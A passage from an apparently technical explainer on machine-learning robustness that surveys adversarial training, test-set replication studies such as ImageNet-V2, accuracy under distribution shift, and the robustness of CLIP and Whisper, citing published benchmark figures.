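The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered images instead of, or alongside, the originals. It minimises the loss under the worst permitted change:

minimise over *w* the average of [ max over δ of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; *w*) ]

The change δ may shift each pixel value by at most ε. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually set ε to 8/255, about 3% of the full range. Training alternates between the two halves of the problem:

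1. Take a mini-batch of training images.
2. Alter each image in about ten small steps that raise the loss, without exceeding the limit.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.
4. Repeat with the next mini-batch, since the new weights have different weak points.

For a linear model, the worst change lowers the signed score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A prediction stays correct only if its signed score was larger than that. The faint average in the toy example is 99.7% accurate, but an attacker can flip its predictions by shifting it by 0.031, because the signal is only 0.01. A network that stops using such patterns will usually be less accurate on ordinary images.

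RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under attack. It uses a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack and records a lower figure when another attack causes more errors. These are some of its CIFAR-10 entries as of April 2026.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.00% |
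| Adversarial, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Fast adversarial, 2020 | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| Adversarial with early stopping, 2020 | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Best entry, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The networks also differ in size and architecture, so the table does not isolate the effect of each method. The best entry, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), nearly closes the gap in ordinary accuracy, but its training used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. Searching for the worst change also makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy is only 42.66%.

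All these figures are upper limits, because a better attack might still be found. The second-ranked entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, higher than the top-ranked entry, but 73.10% under an attack adapted to its defence. Another defence's score fell from 18.50% to 7.40% under further attacks.

### When adversarial training fails

Robust accuracy depends heavily on when training stops. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed in 2014 that a network's error on altered digits kept changing after its error on ordinary ones had levelled off, so they used the altered digits to decide when to stop. Rice, Wong and Kolter studied the effect of stopping time systematically in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). They found that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines, even as the network gets better at resisting attacks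 on its training images. This decline is called robust overfitting. Stopping near the peak improved robust accuracy about as much as almost all the more elaborate methods published up to then.

Faster adversarial training can fail more abruptly. Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that one large step from a random point within the limit can replace the usual search of many small steps. But robust accuracy sometimes collapsed to almost zero within one epoch. The network still resisted the single-step changes used in training but no longer resisted changes found by more careful searches, so tests using only single-step changes would miss the failure. They called this collapse catastrophic overfitting, and recommended testing with a stronger attack during training and stopping when the collapse begins.

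*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that minor changes to the architecture and training scheme also significantly affected robustness on ImageNet. The most important change was to the first stage of the network, which cuts the image into patches. It was replaced with a few convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image.

### Would more computing power solve it?

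Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the results. Larger networks and datasets shrink the first two terms but not *E*, which depends on the quality of the synthetic images. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at around 90% even with perfect images.

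In a small test by the same team, people also classified about 90% of these altered images correctly. The other 10% had changed so much that their original labels no longer fit. A robust accuracy of 100% is therefore the wrong target, because a network could reach it only by giving some images labels that people would reject.

The team estimates that reaching the human level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs, compared with a little over 10²¹ operations for their best network. The estimate extrapolates far beyond any network they trained and assumes that methods don't improve, so it is mainly an argument that scaling up existing methods will not be enough.

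### Speech and text

Speech recognisers have the same weakness. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner added quiet noise to recordings so that DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser, transcribed them as any phrase they chose. The altered recordings were more than 99.9% similar to the originals. The attack required full access to the network and stopped working when the sound was played through a loudspeaker.

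Newer speech recognisers handle ordinary noise better but can still be fooled. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested OpenAI's Whisper, which copes well with background noise and unfamiliar recordings. Very small adversarial changes to the audio still made its transcriptions much worse, and could make it output a sentence the attacker had chosen.

A word cannot be changed by 1/255 as a pixel value can, so attackers swap words or add short strings that do not change the right answer for a human reader. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025) tested language models of many sizes on tasks that included spotting spam. Without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently more resistant to attack. Adversarial training helped, but attackers could steadily raise their success rate by using more computing power, and at the sizes tested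 this took less computing power than strengthening the defence.

### Worst cases and ordinary use

A classifier can have a robust accuracy of zero without failing often in ordinary use. The same CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly. Errors from cameras and microphones do not line up with a network's weights. In the linear example, random noise would have to produce a result almost 400 standard deviations from its average to match the adversarial change.

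Blur, fog and compression usually alter an image more than an adversarial change does, but networks can learn to handle them well. RobustBench ranks networks separately on such damage, and the best are right 92.78% of the time. Different networks lead its adversarial ranking. Whisper tolerates natural noise but does not resist adversarial noise. Builders worried about bad weather or cheap cameras should therefore test for those conditions directly.

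Worst-case results matter more when someone benefits from a mistake, as with spam, fraud or banned images. But attackers do not have to limit their changes to 8/255 per pixel. A spammer can rewrite the whole message, and a fraudster can try many versions until one gets through. High robust accuracy on a leaderboard shows resistance to only one kind of change, so the builder still has to consider what else an attacker could do.

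## How well does a test score predict accuracy on new data?

A test score usually predicts which of two classifiers will do better on new data, but it doesn't reliably predict how accurate either will be. When researchers built a new ImageNet test set by the original method, the classifiers they tried scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it, yet their ranking hardly changed. However, on some new data, and on large parts of other datasets, classifiers with better test scores do worse.

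### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

By 2019, researchers had been choosing classifiers by their scores on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for almost ten years, so the usual guarantee that a test score predicts accuracy on new data no longer applied. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images to find out how much this mattered. For ImageNet, they took Flickr photographs from about the same years as the originals, had crowd workers check them under the original instructions, and kept ten per category. This is the ImageNet-V2 set in the earlier tables. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection behind the original, and two graduate students took the role of the original labellers.

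| Classifier | Original test | New test | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best available | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, 110-layer residual network | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 points |
| CIFAR-10, random features (not deep learning) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet, best available | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| ImageNet, 152-layer residual network | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
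| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

Chance can't explain drops in accuracy this large on test sets of this size. Years of tuning classifiers to the old test images probably didn't cause them either. The newest classifiers tended to lose the least accuracy, although they came after the most tuning and should have lost the most if tuning were the cause. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set was associated with about 1.7 extra points on the new one. For ImageNet, the figure was about 1.1. Of the 15 classifiers listed in the summary by Recht and colleagues, none moved more than three places in the ranking. However, Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning had inflated every score by the same amount.

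The remaining possible cause was the images themselves. Ten or more workers had judged whether each candidate photograph showed the category, and the share who said yes is the photograph's selection frequency. The team assembled three ImageNet test sets from the same pool, changing only how they used selection frequency.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
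|---|---|---|
| Match the original images' selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The team reviewed all three sets by hand to remove wrong labels. The seemingly minor choice of how many workers had to agree still changed average accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks developed after AlexNet.

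### Were the new photographs harder?

The first rule should have produced images no harder than the originals, whose average selection frequency was 0.71. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed why the new images were harder. They compare the problem to matching a pile of two-headed coins with a pile of fair coins. If you toss every coin ten times, a few of the fair ones will land heads every time. These coins match the two-headed coins on the recorded tosses, but they are still fair.

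Ten workers' votes are a similarly noisy measure of how recognisable a photograph is. The original ImageNet images had already been filtered, while the new candidates came from an unfiltered pool with many unclear pictures. A new photograph that scored 0.75 was therefore more likely than an original with the same score to have a score that was too high by chance. In a simplified version of the team's model, with illustrative values for the two pools, matching on ten votes gives a set in which 71% of images have the intended distribution of clarity and 29% have that of the unfiltered pool.

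Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were less clear. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Simpler corrections left 4.6 or 5.7 points unexplained, so the size of the remainder depends on statistical assumptions.

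Most of the drop in accuracy on ImageNet thus seems to come from photographs that people also found less clear, so it is weaker evidence of brittleness than it first appeared. In practice, though, accuracy still depends on how the pictures were chosen as well as on the classifier. A classifier that scores 80% may get 70% when someone follows the same procedure with slightly different pictures. CIFAR-10 may be different, because in a small experiment by Recht and colleagues, people did about as well on the new images as on the old ones, even on the images that the classifiers found hardest.

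### Accuracy on the line

Percentages are awkward for comparing drops in accuracy because a point is harder to gain near 100%. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% reduces them by only 2%. The probit transformation adjusts for this by replacing an accuracy *a* with Φ⁻¹(*a*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale, the step from 98% to 99% is about eleven times as long as the step from 50% to 51%.

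The CIFAR-10 results look much more regular on the probit scale. The best network's accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points and the random-features classifier's by 12.5, but both drops are about 0.45 on this scale.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a pattern could arise. Give each classifier a skill *s* and each image a difficulty τ, and suppose the classifier is right with probability Φ(*s* − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy *a* satisfies

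Φ⁻¹(*a*) = (*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1)

The right-hand side is a linear function of skill for any test set, so accuracy on one test set is a linear function of accuracy on another when both are on the probit scale. Suppose σ is 1 for both sets and the new images are harder by 0.5 on average. A classifier that scored 60% on the old set gets 46% on the new one, one that scored 80% gets 69%, and one that scored 95% gets 90%. The better classifiers lose fewer points even though the increase in difficulty is the same for all of them.

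In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested how widely the pattern holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to the latest neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data. The *R*² in the table is the share of the variation in accuracy on new data that a straight line accounts for, after the probit transformation.

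| Training source and new data | Models | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10; a rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10; ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10; the same test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet; ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images; later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras; new cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
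| Wildlife cameras; new cameras, models trained from random weights | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing the size of the network, the length of training or the number of training images shifted a model's test score and its accuracy on new data together, along the same line. This suggested that raising the ordinary test score would also raise accuracy on new data. Separate work on robustness did not seem to help much. Even an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell almost exactly on the line when Recht and colleagues tested it on their new images.

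The linear pattern also had clear exceptions. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours in tissue images, and the new data come from a hospital absent from the training set. Models that were 95% accurate on the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. The spread remained after averaging each model over ten training runs, so the differences between seeds described earlier do not fully explain it. The pattern was also weak for CIFAR-10 images with added random noise, where *R*² was only 0.44. When the noise had the same statistical structure as the images, *R*² rose to 0.93.

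A theoretical result by Miller and colleagues helps explain when classifiers' accuracies on the original test and on new data should fall on a line. They consider linear classifiers that separate two classes of data, each a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. In the new data, the clouds are shifted in a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one a classifier relies on, so the shift affects all classifiers in nearly the same way and their accuracies stay on a line. The accuracies can fall off the line if an attacker who knows the classifiers picks the direction. A shortcut that stops working is arguably closer to that case, because the data change in a feature that some classifiers have learned to use.

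### When a better score means worse results

Suppose a classifier can label a picture by the animal in it, which gives the right answer 80% of the time on any data, or by the background, which gives the right answer 90% of the time on data from the training source and 50% of the time elsewhere. If it uses the background for a randomly chosen share *m* of pictures and the animal for the rest, its accuracy is 80 + 10*m* per cent on a held-out test set from the training source and 80 − 30*m* per cent on new data from elsewhere. Increasing *m* therefore lowers accuracy on the new data by three points for every point it adds to the test score.

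Teney, Oh and colleagues found a trade-off in practice between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, 2022). They took ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17 with different seeds and retrained only the final layer of each, for one to ten epochs and with ten further seeds. For nearly every pretrained network, accuracy on the hospitals in the training data and accuracy on a new hospital moved in opposite directions as the number of epochs changed.

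The effect was small among these ordinary models, which had similar accuracy at the familiar hospitals. It became obvious when the team added about 24,000 models trained with a penalty for relying on the same features as one another. Among these, accuracy at the familiar hospitals and at the new one rose together up to a point, beyond which models that did better at the familiar hospitals did worse at the new one.

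An earlier large study by Wenzel and colleagues reported no trade-off of this kind. Teney and colleagues reproduced that result from their own data by keeping only the models trained for ten epochs and plotting all the pretraining seeds together. Differences between the pretrained networks then hid the pattern within each one. They also tested five further datasets with standard training methods and found inverse patterns to varying degrees in four, most clearly on Waterbirds and on a collection of research papers.

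These results are compatible with the straight lines, which run from very weak classifiers to the best available. Over that range, skill at the task matters more than anything else. The trade-off applies among good models from one pipeline, which are usually the models a builder has to choose between. Builders often stop training when accuracy on familiar validation data peaks. In the Waterbirds and research-paper experiments, the epoch where that accuracy peaked was not the one that worked best on the new data.

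### What an average can hide

Even when accuracy on new data rises with the test score, it may not rise for every kind of input. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for parts of well-known datasets where the relation reverses. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same source and measure each one's accuracy on held-out data from that source.
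2. Record which models get each of the new examples right.
3. Fix a subset size, and search for the subset of that size on which accuracy has the lowest (ideally most negative) correlation with the held-out accuracy from step 1.
4. Measure the correlation again with models that played no part in the search.

There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so the search gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty if they don't add up to the chosen subset size. The table gives the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

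| Dataset and task | New examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, first new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Camelyon17, second new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, objects in photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
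| PACS, objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The chest X-rays are the only dataset where the selected images make up more than half of the new images. The correlation between test score and accuracy on the new X-rays was 0.86 over all of them but −0.60 over the selected 77%, so the remaining 23% were enough to make the overall correlation strongly positive.

A search like this can easily produce a reversal by chance. Suppose 1,000 models guess at random on 10,000 new images. The models with lower test scores will, by luck, do slightly better than the others on about half of the images. If only those 5,000 images are kept, the correlation between test score and accuracy on them is about −0.87. The chance advantage on each image is tiny, but averaging over thousands of images reduces the other noise and leaves that advantage in place. For 1,000 new models tested on the same 5,000 images,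 the expected correlation would be zero.

The reversals reported by Salaudeen and colleagues held for models that the search had not used, though less strongly when the two groups of models came from different families of architecture. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the method was not simply selecting hard images. Using ranks instead of accuracies, which limits the influence of a few odd models, did not change the conclusions.

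The effect therefore seems real for these images and this kind of model. Its size is harder to interpret, because the search selects examples that go against the trend, and a user's data won't be selected that way. Wrong labels may also contribute, since a more accurate model is more likely to be marked wrong on a mislabelled image. They are very unlikely to account for 77% of a dataset but could matter for 6% of one.

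Knowing what the selected images have in common would help, but this is clear for only some datasets. In Terra Incognita, the selected images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the images left out look more like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. The chest X-ray subset had more patients with certain conditions of the lung lining. For VLCS, a set of ordinary photographs, one description that AI models gave of the differences was "x-ray or radiographic".

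An overall error rate can be a poor guide to how well a system works for a particular group of people. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with Black and white Americans. The word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. A gap remained when the comparison was limited to people saying identical phrases, so vocabulary and grammar did not explain all of the difference. These figures are too old to describe current products.

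### Training for new conditions

Researchers have developed many methods for training classifiers for use in new conditions. Most require data from several sources, called domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and are meant to produce a classifier for another domain, such as sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight of these methods with ordinary training, which pools the data and minimises the average loss. Using their test suite, DomainBed, they held out each domain in turn and trained on the rest, across seven image datasets. They gave every method the same network designs and the same number of attempts to find good settings, training 45,900 networks in total.

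| Method | What it adds to ordinary training | Average accuracy on new domains |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | Makes the features' means and covariances match across domains | 67.2% |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of images from different domains | 67.1% |
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 67.0% |
| Domain-adversarial training | Makes it hard to tell from the features which domain an image came from | 66.4% |
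| Invariant risk minimisation | Looks for features for which one final layer is best in every domain | 66.0% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to the domains with the highest loss | 65.5% |

The three methods missing from the table scored between 66.1% and 66.8%. Ordinary training also beat the best previously published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. They attribute this to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and acknowledge that some of the rival methods might improve with the same care. Much of the progress reported earlier may have come from comparing new methods with a weak version of ordinary training.

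The way the builder chose the settings affected accuracy more than most of the methods did. The figures above are for settings chosen by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. Choosing them by accuracy on a whole held-out training domain lowered ordinary training's average accuracy to 63.8%, while using images from the new domain raised it to 68.9%.

Coloured MNIST shows most clearly that test scores from familiar domains can fail to identify the classifier that does best on a new one. In this dataset, the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from one domain to the next. Invariant risk minimisation, a training method designed for such cases, reached 70.2% accuracy against 58.5% for ordinary training when settings were chosen on the new domain. When settings were chosen on the training domains, the two methods scored 51.8% and 52.0%.

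### Warning signs without new data

The ordinary test score misses some failures, so several groups have looked for other warning signs in data from the training source. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) examines how a network arranges images internally. Just before its final layer, a network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the images of one class form a cloud of points. If training squeezes these clouds into few dimensions, the network may have kept only the features it needs for its own classes.

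The team tested this idea on networks from a public library that offers two sets of weights for each design, the second always with higher ImageNet accuracy. They predicted which set would work better on nine other tasks, such as recognising flowers or cars, after retraining only the final layer. Predictions based on two measures of the clouds' shape were correct in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was correct only 37% of the time across all the designs.

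That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the first set of weights scored better on the shape measures in nearly every case, and always choosing the first set would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons (67%). The task was also to learn new classes rather than to recognise familiar ones in new conditions. When Chou and colleagues tested networks on damaged versions of familiar images, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

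Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, tried to predict a failure in small networks trained to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Every training image had a coloured pixel in the corner that revealed the correct answer. In many runs, accuracy with and without the pixel rose together for a while before a lasting gap opened. Monin used a simple predictor to determine, from the last 100 training steps, whether the gap would open within the next 200. Its inputs were nine quantities measured during training, including the loss, the size of the gradient and the network's average confidence.

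The method was right 71 to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the number of training steps alone was no help. On runs where no gap opened, it raised a false alarm at about 3% of the points checked. The method's accuracy fell to 58% on a different network design, although a version that used only the confidence measures transferred better. The experiment left out runs where the gap opened very early, so the method was not tested on the fastest failures.

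*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting failures to generalise as a significant challenge for current methods of interpreting networks. It describes testing whether a model's answers stay the same after slight transformations of the inputs as a simpler and more promising check. The builder still has to choose transformations that resemble the changes that will occur when the model is in use.

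Each of these signals depends on some assumption about what will change. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that each training method likewise assumes that something stays the same between the old domains and the new one, and that this assumption can't be tested in advance. Monin's predictor could learn to recognize an approaching failure only because images without the pixel had already shown which runs failed.

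## Do larger datasets and pretrained models remove the problem?

Larger datasets and pretrained models reduce the problem but do not remove it. Models trained on hundreds of millions of examples from the web lose much less accuracy in many new conditions than classifiers trained only on ImageNet. Part of this gain comes from training data that already include those conditions. Further training on a narrow dataset can undo some of the gain.

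### Learning from captions

OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web. One of its two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. Training makes each image's list similar to the list for its own text and different from the lists for other texts.

To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a lemon", and CLIP picks the caption that best matches the picture:

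label = the *j* that maximises *g*(*x*) · *h*(*s*ⱼ)

Here *g*(*x*) is the list for the image, *h*(*s*ⱼ) is the list for caption *j*, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This method is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled training examples for the task.

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) evaluates a large version of CLIP on several of the test sets described earlier. The table compares CLIP's results with those of the ViT-B network from the first section.

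| Test images | ViT-B ImageNet classifier | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 81.5% | 76.6% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Sketches | 35.4% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 16.0% | 77.7% |

CLIP was less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs but far more accurate on sketches and on ImageNet-A. The comparison is somewhat unfair because this CLIP network is larger and because ImageNet-A consists of photographs that an ImageNet-trained network got wrong, which favours models trained on other data.

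A fairer measure uses the straight-line pattern from the previous section. Researchers fit a curve β that predicts a model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on ImageNet, using only models trained on ImageNet. A new model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

ρ = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

Years of work on training methods had produced almost no effective robustness on these tests, but CLIP had a lot. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP models lose about 6 (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*).

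*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found this gain only under natural shifts, where the new images differ because of how people took or made them. On the rest of its benchmark, CLIP was generally no more robust than comparable ImageNet models.

Newer models do better on the same tests. According to *DINOv3* (2025), the two strongest image-text models, SigLIP 2 and the model from *Perception Encoder* (2025), now outperform the best network trained on labelled images when tested on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. The DINOv3 model, which learned from images without text, came close to Perception Encoder on both tests and beat the other models on artificially damaged images. Each model used a final classifier trained on ImageNet, so these results are not zero-shot.

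Chatbots that answer questions about images still have trouble with unusual inputs. *OODBench* (2026) found important weaknesses when familiar kinds of object appeared in unfamiliar conditions. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested models on damaged images and found that having more weights did not reliably make a model more robust. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), which tested classification and other tasks on difficult natural images, concluded that researchers need better methods for making the image-reading parts of these models more robust.

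### Speech from the web

OpenAI applied the same idea to speech with Whisper (2022). It trained the model on 680,000 hours of web audio with transcripts of uneven quality, then tested it on existing speech datasets without training it on any of them.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) compares Whisper with wav2vec 2.0, a speech recogniser trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Whisper's developers chose wav2vec 2.0 because the two systems made the same number of errors on LibriSpeech, so any difference on other datasets would reflect robustness. The table gives their word error rates.

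| Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| TED talks | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Common Voice (volunteers reading sentences) | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Switchboard (telephone calls) | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| CORAAL (interviews with African American speakers) | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| Average of all 13 test sets other than LibriSpeech clean | 29.3% | 12.8% |

The developers also compared the systems with a person. Recognisers trained on LibriSpeech matched or beat the person on LibriSpeech but made about twice as many errors as the person did on other recordings. The best Whisper models roughly matched the person on both. The comparison used only one person, and the developers warn that their rules for ignoring differences in spelling and punctuation may suit Whisper's transcription style.

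With very little background noise, many systems trained on LibriSpeech made fewer errors than Whisper on that dataset. Whisper made fewer errors than those systems in pub noise when the speech had less than ten times the power of the noise. As described earlier, deliberate changes to the audio still easily caused Whisper to make errors.

More data helped, but with diminishing returns. Across languages, Whisper's word error rate halved for every 16-fold increase in training audio, which corresponds to

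error ∝ (hours of audio)^(−1/4)

At that rate, cutting an error rate from 16% to 4% takes 256 times as much audio. The pattern comes from comparing languages rather than adding data to one language, and Whisper did much worse than the pattern predicts on some languages with unusual scripts, such as Hebrew and Korean. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) still presents Whisper as the most prominent example of this approach, and attributes its tolerance of noise and accents to the variety of its training data.

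### Where the gain comes from

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. Fang and colleagues examined five possible causes of its robustness separately.

| Possible cause | Test | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Train on random subsets of the same data | No change |
| Learning from text | Train on the same images with captions or with labels | No change |
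| Captions used for classification | Vary the wording and the category names | No real gain |
| Contrastive loss, which rewards similar lists for matching items | Train on ImageNet with several such losses | Little or none |
| Source of the images | Train on a different collection | Large gain |

The evidence on the number of images came from earlier studies. To test the effect of learning from text, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They trained one network on the photographs with this text, as CLIP does, and another on the same photographs with their ordinary labels. Both networks followed the usual ImageNet line. When the first network started with the text encoder from OpenAI's trained CLIP, its accuracy rose but its effective robustness did not.

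They also tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness with hardly any text. They pretrained a network on 14.8 million Flickr photographs, without their text, from a collection on which CLIP training was known to give robust models. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million photographs whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category. The network was 35.7% accurate on ImageNet and 18.8% accurate on average on shifted data, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same collection. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

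Text therefore seems to help mainly by making varied data easy to collect, since nobody has to label the images by hand. The experiments do not show which property of the varied data matters, because the Flickr collection differs from ImageNet in many ways, including its subjects, styles and camera angles.

### Were the sketches already in the training data?

Sketches differ from the photographs used to train an ImageNet network, but they are common on the web, where CLIP's training images were collected. CLIP may do well on ImageNet-Sketch because its training data included many similar pictures.

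Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this on LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION, compared with 0.04% in the ImageNet training set. They then removed the closest matches:

1. For each test sketch, find the most similar image in the ImageNet training set.
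2. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to the sketch than that one.
3. Train a new CLIP model on the remaining images.

Removing the close matches eliminated 8.3 million of about 201 million images, but CLIP's accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14% on sketches, so close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

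However, the procedure left many other sketches in place. Given a test sketch of a dog, it removed similar sketches of dogs but not sketches of cats, from which a network can still learn what sketches look like. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore tried to remove every drawing, painting and other rendition (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They sorted 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to sort the rest, and kept 57 million images that were almost certainly natural photographs. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets.

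The table shows the average accuracy of CLIP models trained on 57 million images each.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions such as drawings in its training data, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on them. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same at larger scales but could not test it.

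These results leave some of CLIP's robustness unexplained. On ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which contain natural photographs, the model trained only on photographs had as much effective robustness as the one trained on all the images. That gain may also come from seeing similar conditions in training, since web photographs show objects from many angles and in many settings. The experiment did not remove such photographs, so it can't show whether they caused the gain.

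Training on more photographs also helped somewhat with renditions such as drawings, because models then needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. But a modest number of examples from the new conditions helps a classifier far more than a large number of extra examples from the old ones. Collecting data at web scale also exposes a model to the poisoning described earlier.

### What fine-tuning can undo

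Zero-shot CLIP is often not accurate enough for a specialised task. Wortsman and colleagues found that it was right less than 30% of the time on a set of satellite images and on a set of wildlife-camera photographs. Developers usually respond by fine-tuning the model, which raises accuracy on the new task but can reduce robustness.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of adapting pretrained networks, including CLIP, on ten datasets with test data drawn from a different distribution than the training data.

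| What the builder trains | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last layer | 83% | 66% |
| All layers | 85% | 59% |
| The last layer first, then all layers | about 86% | about 69% |

A small example shows why training all the layers at once can do harm. Suppose the right answer is *x*₁ + *x*₂, and the network computes

*v*(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂)

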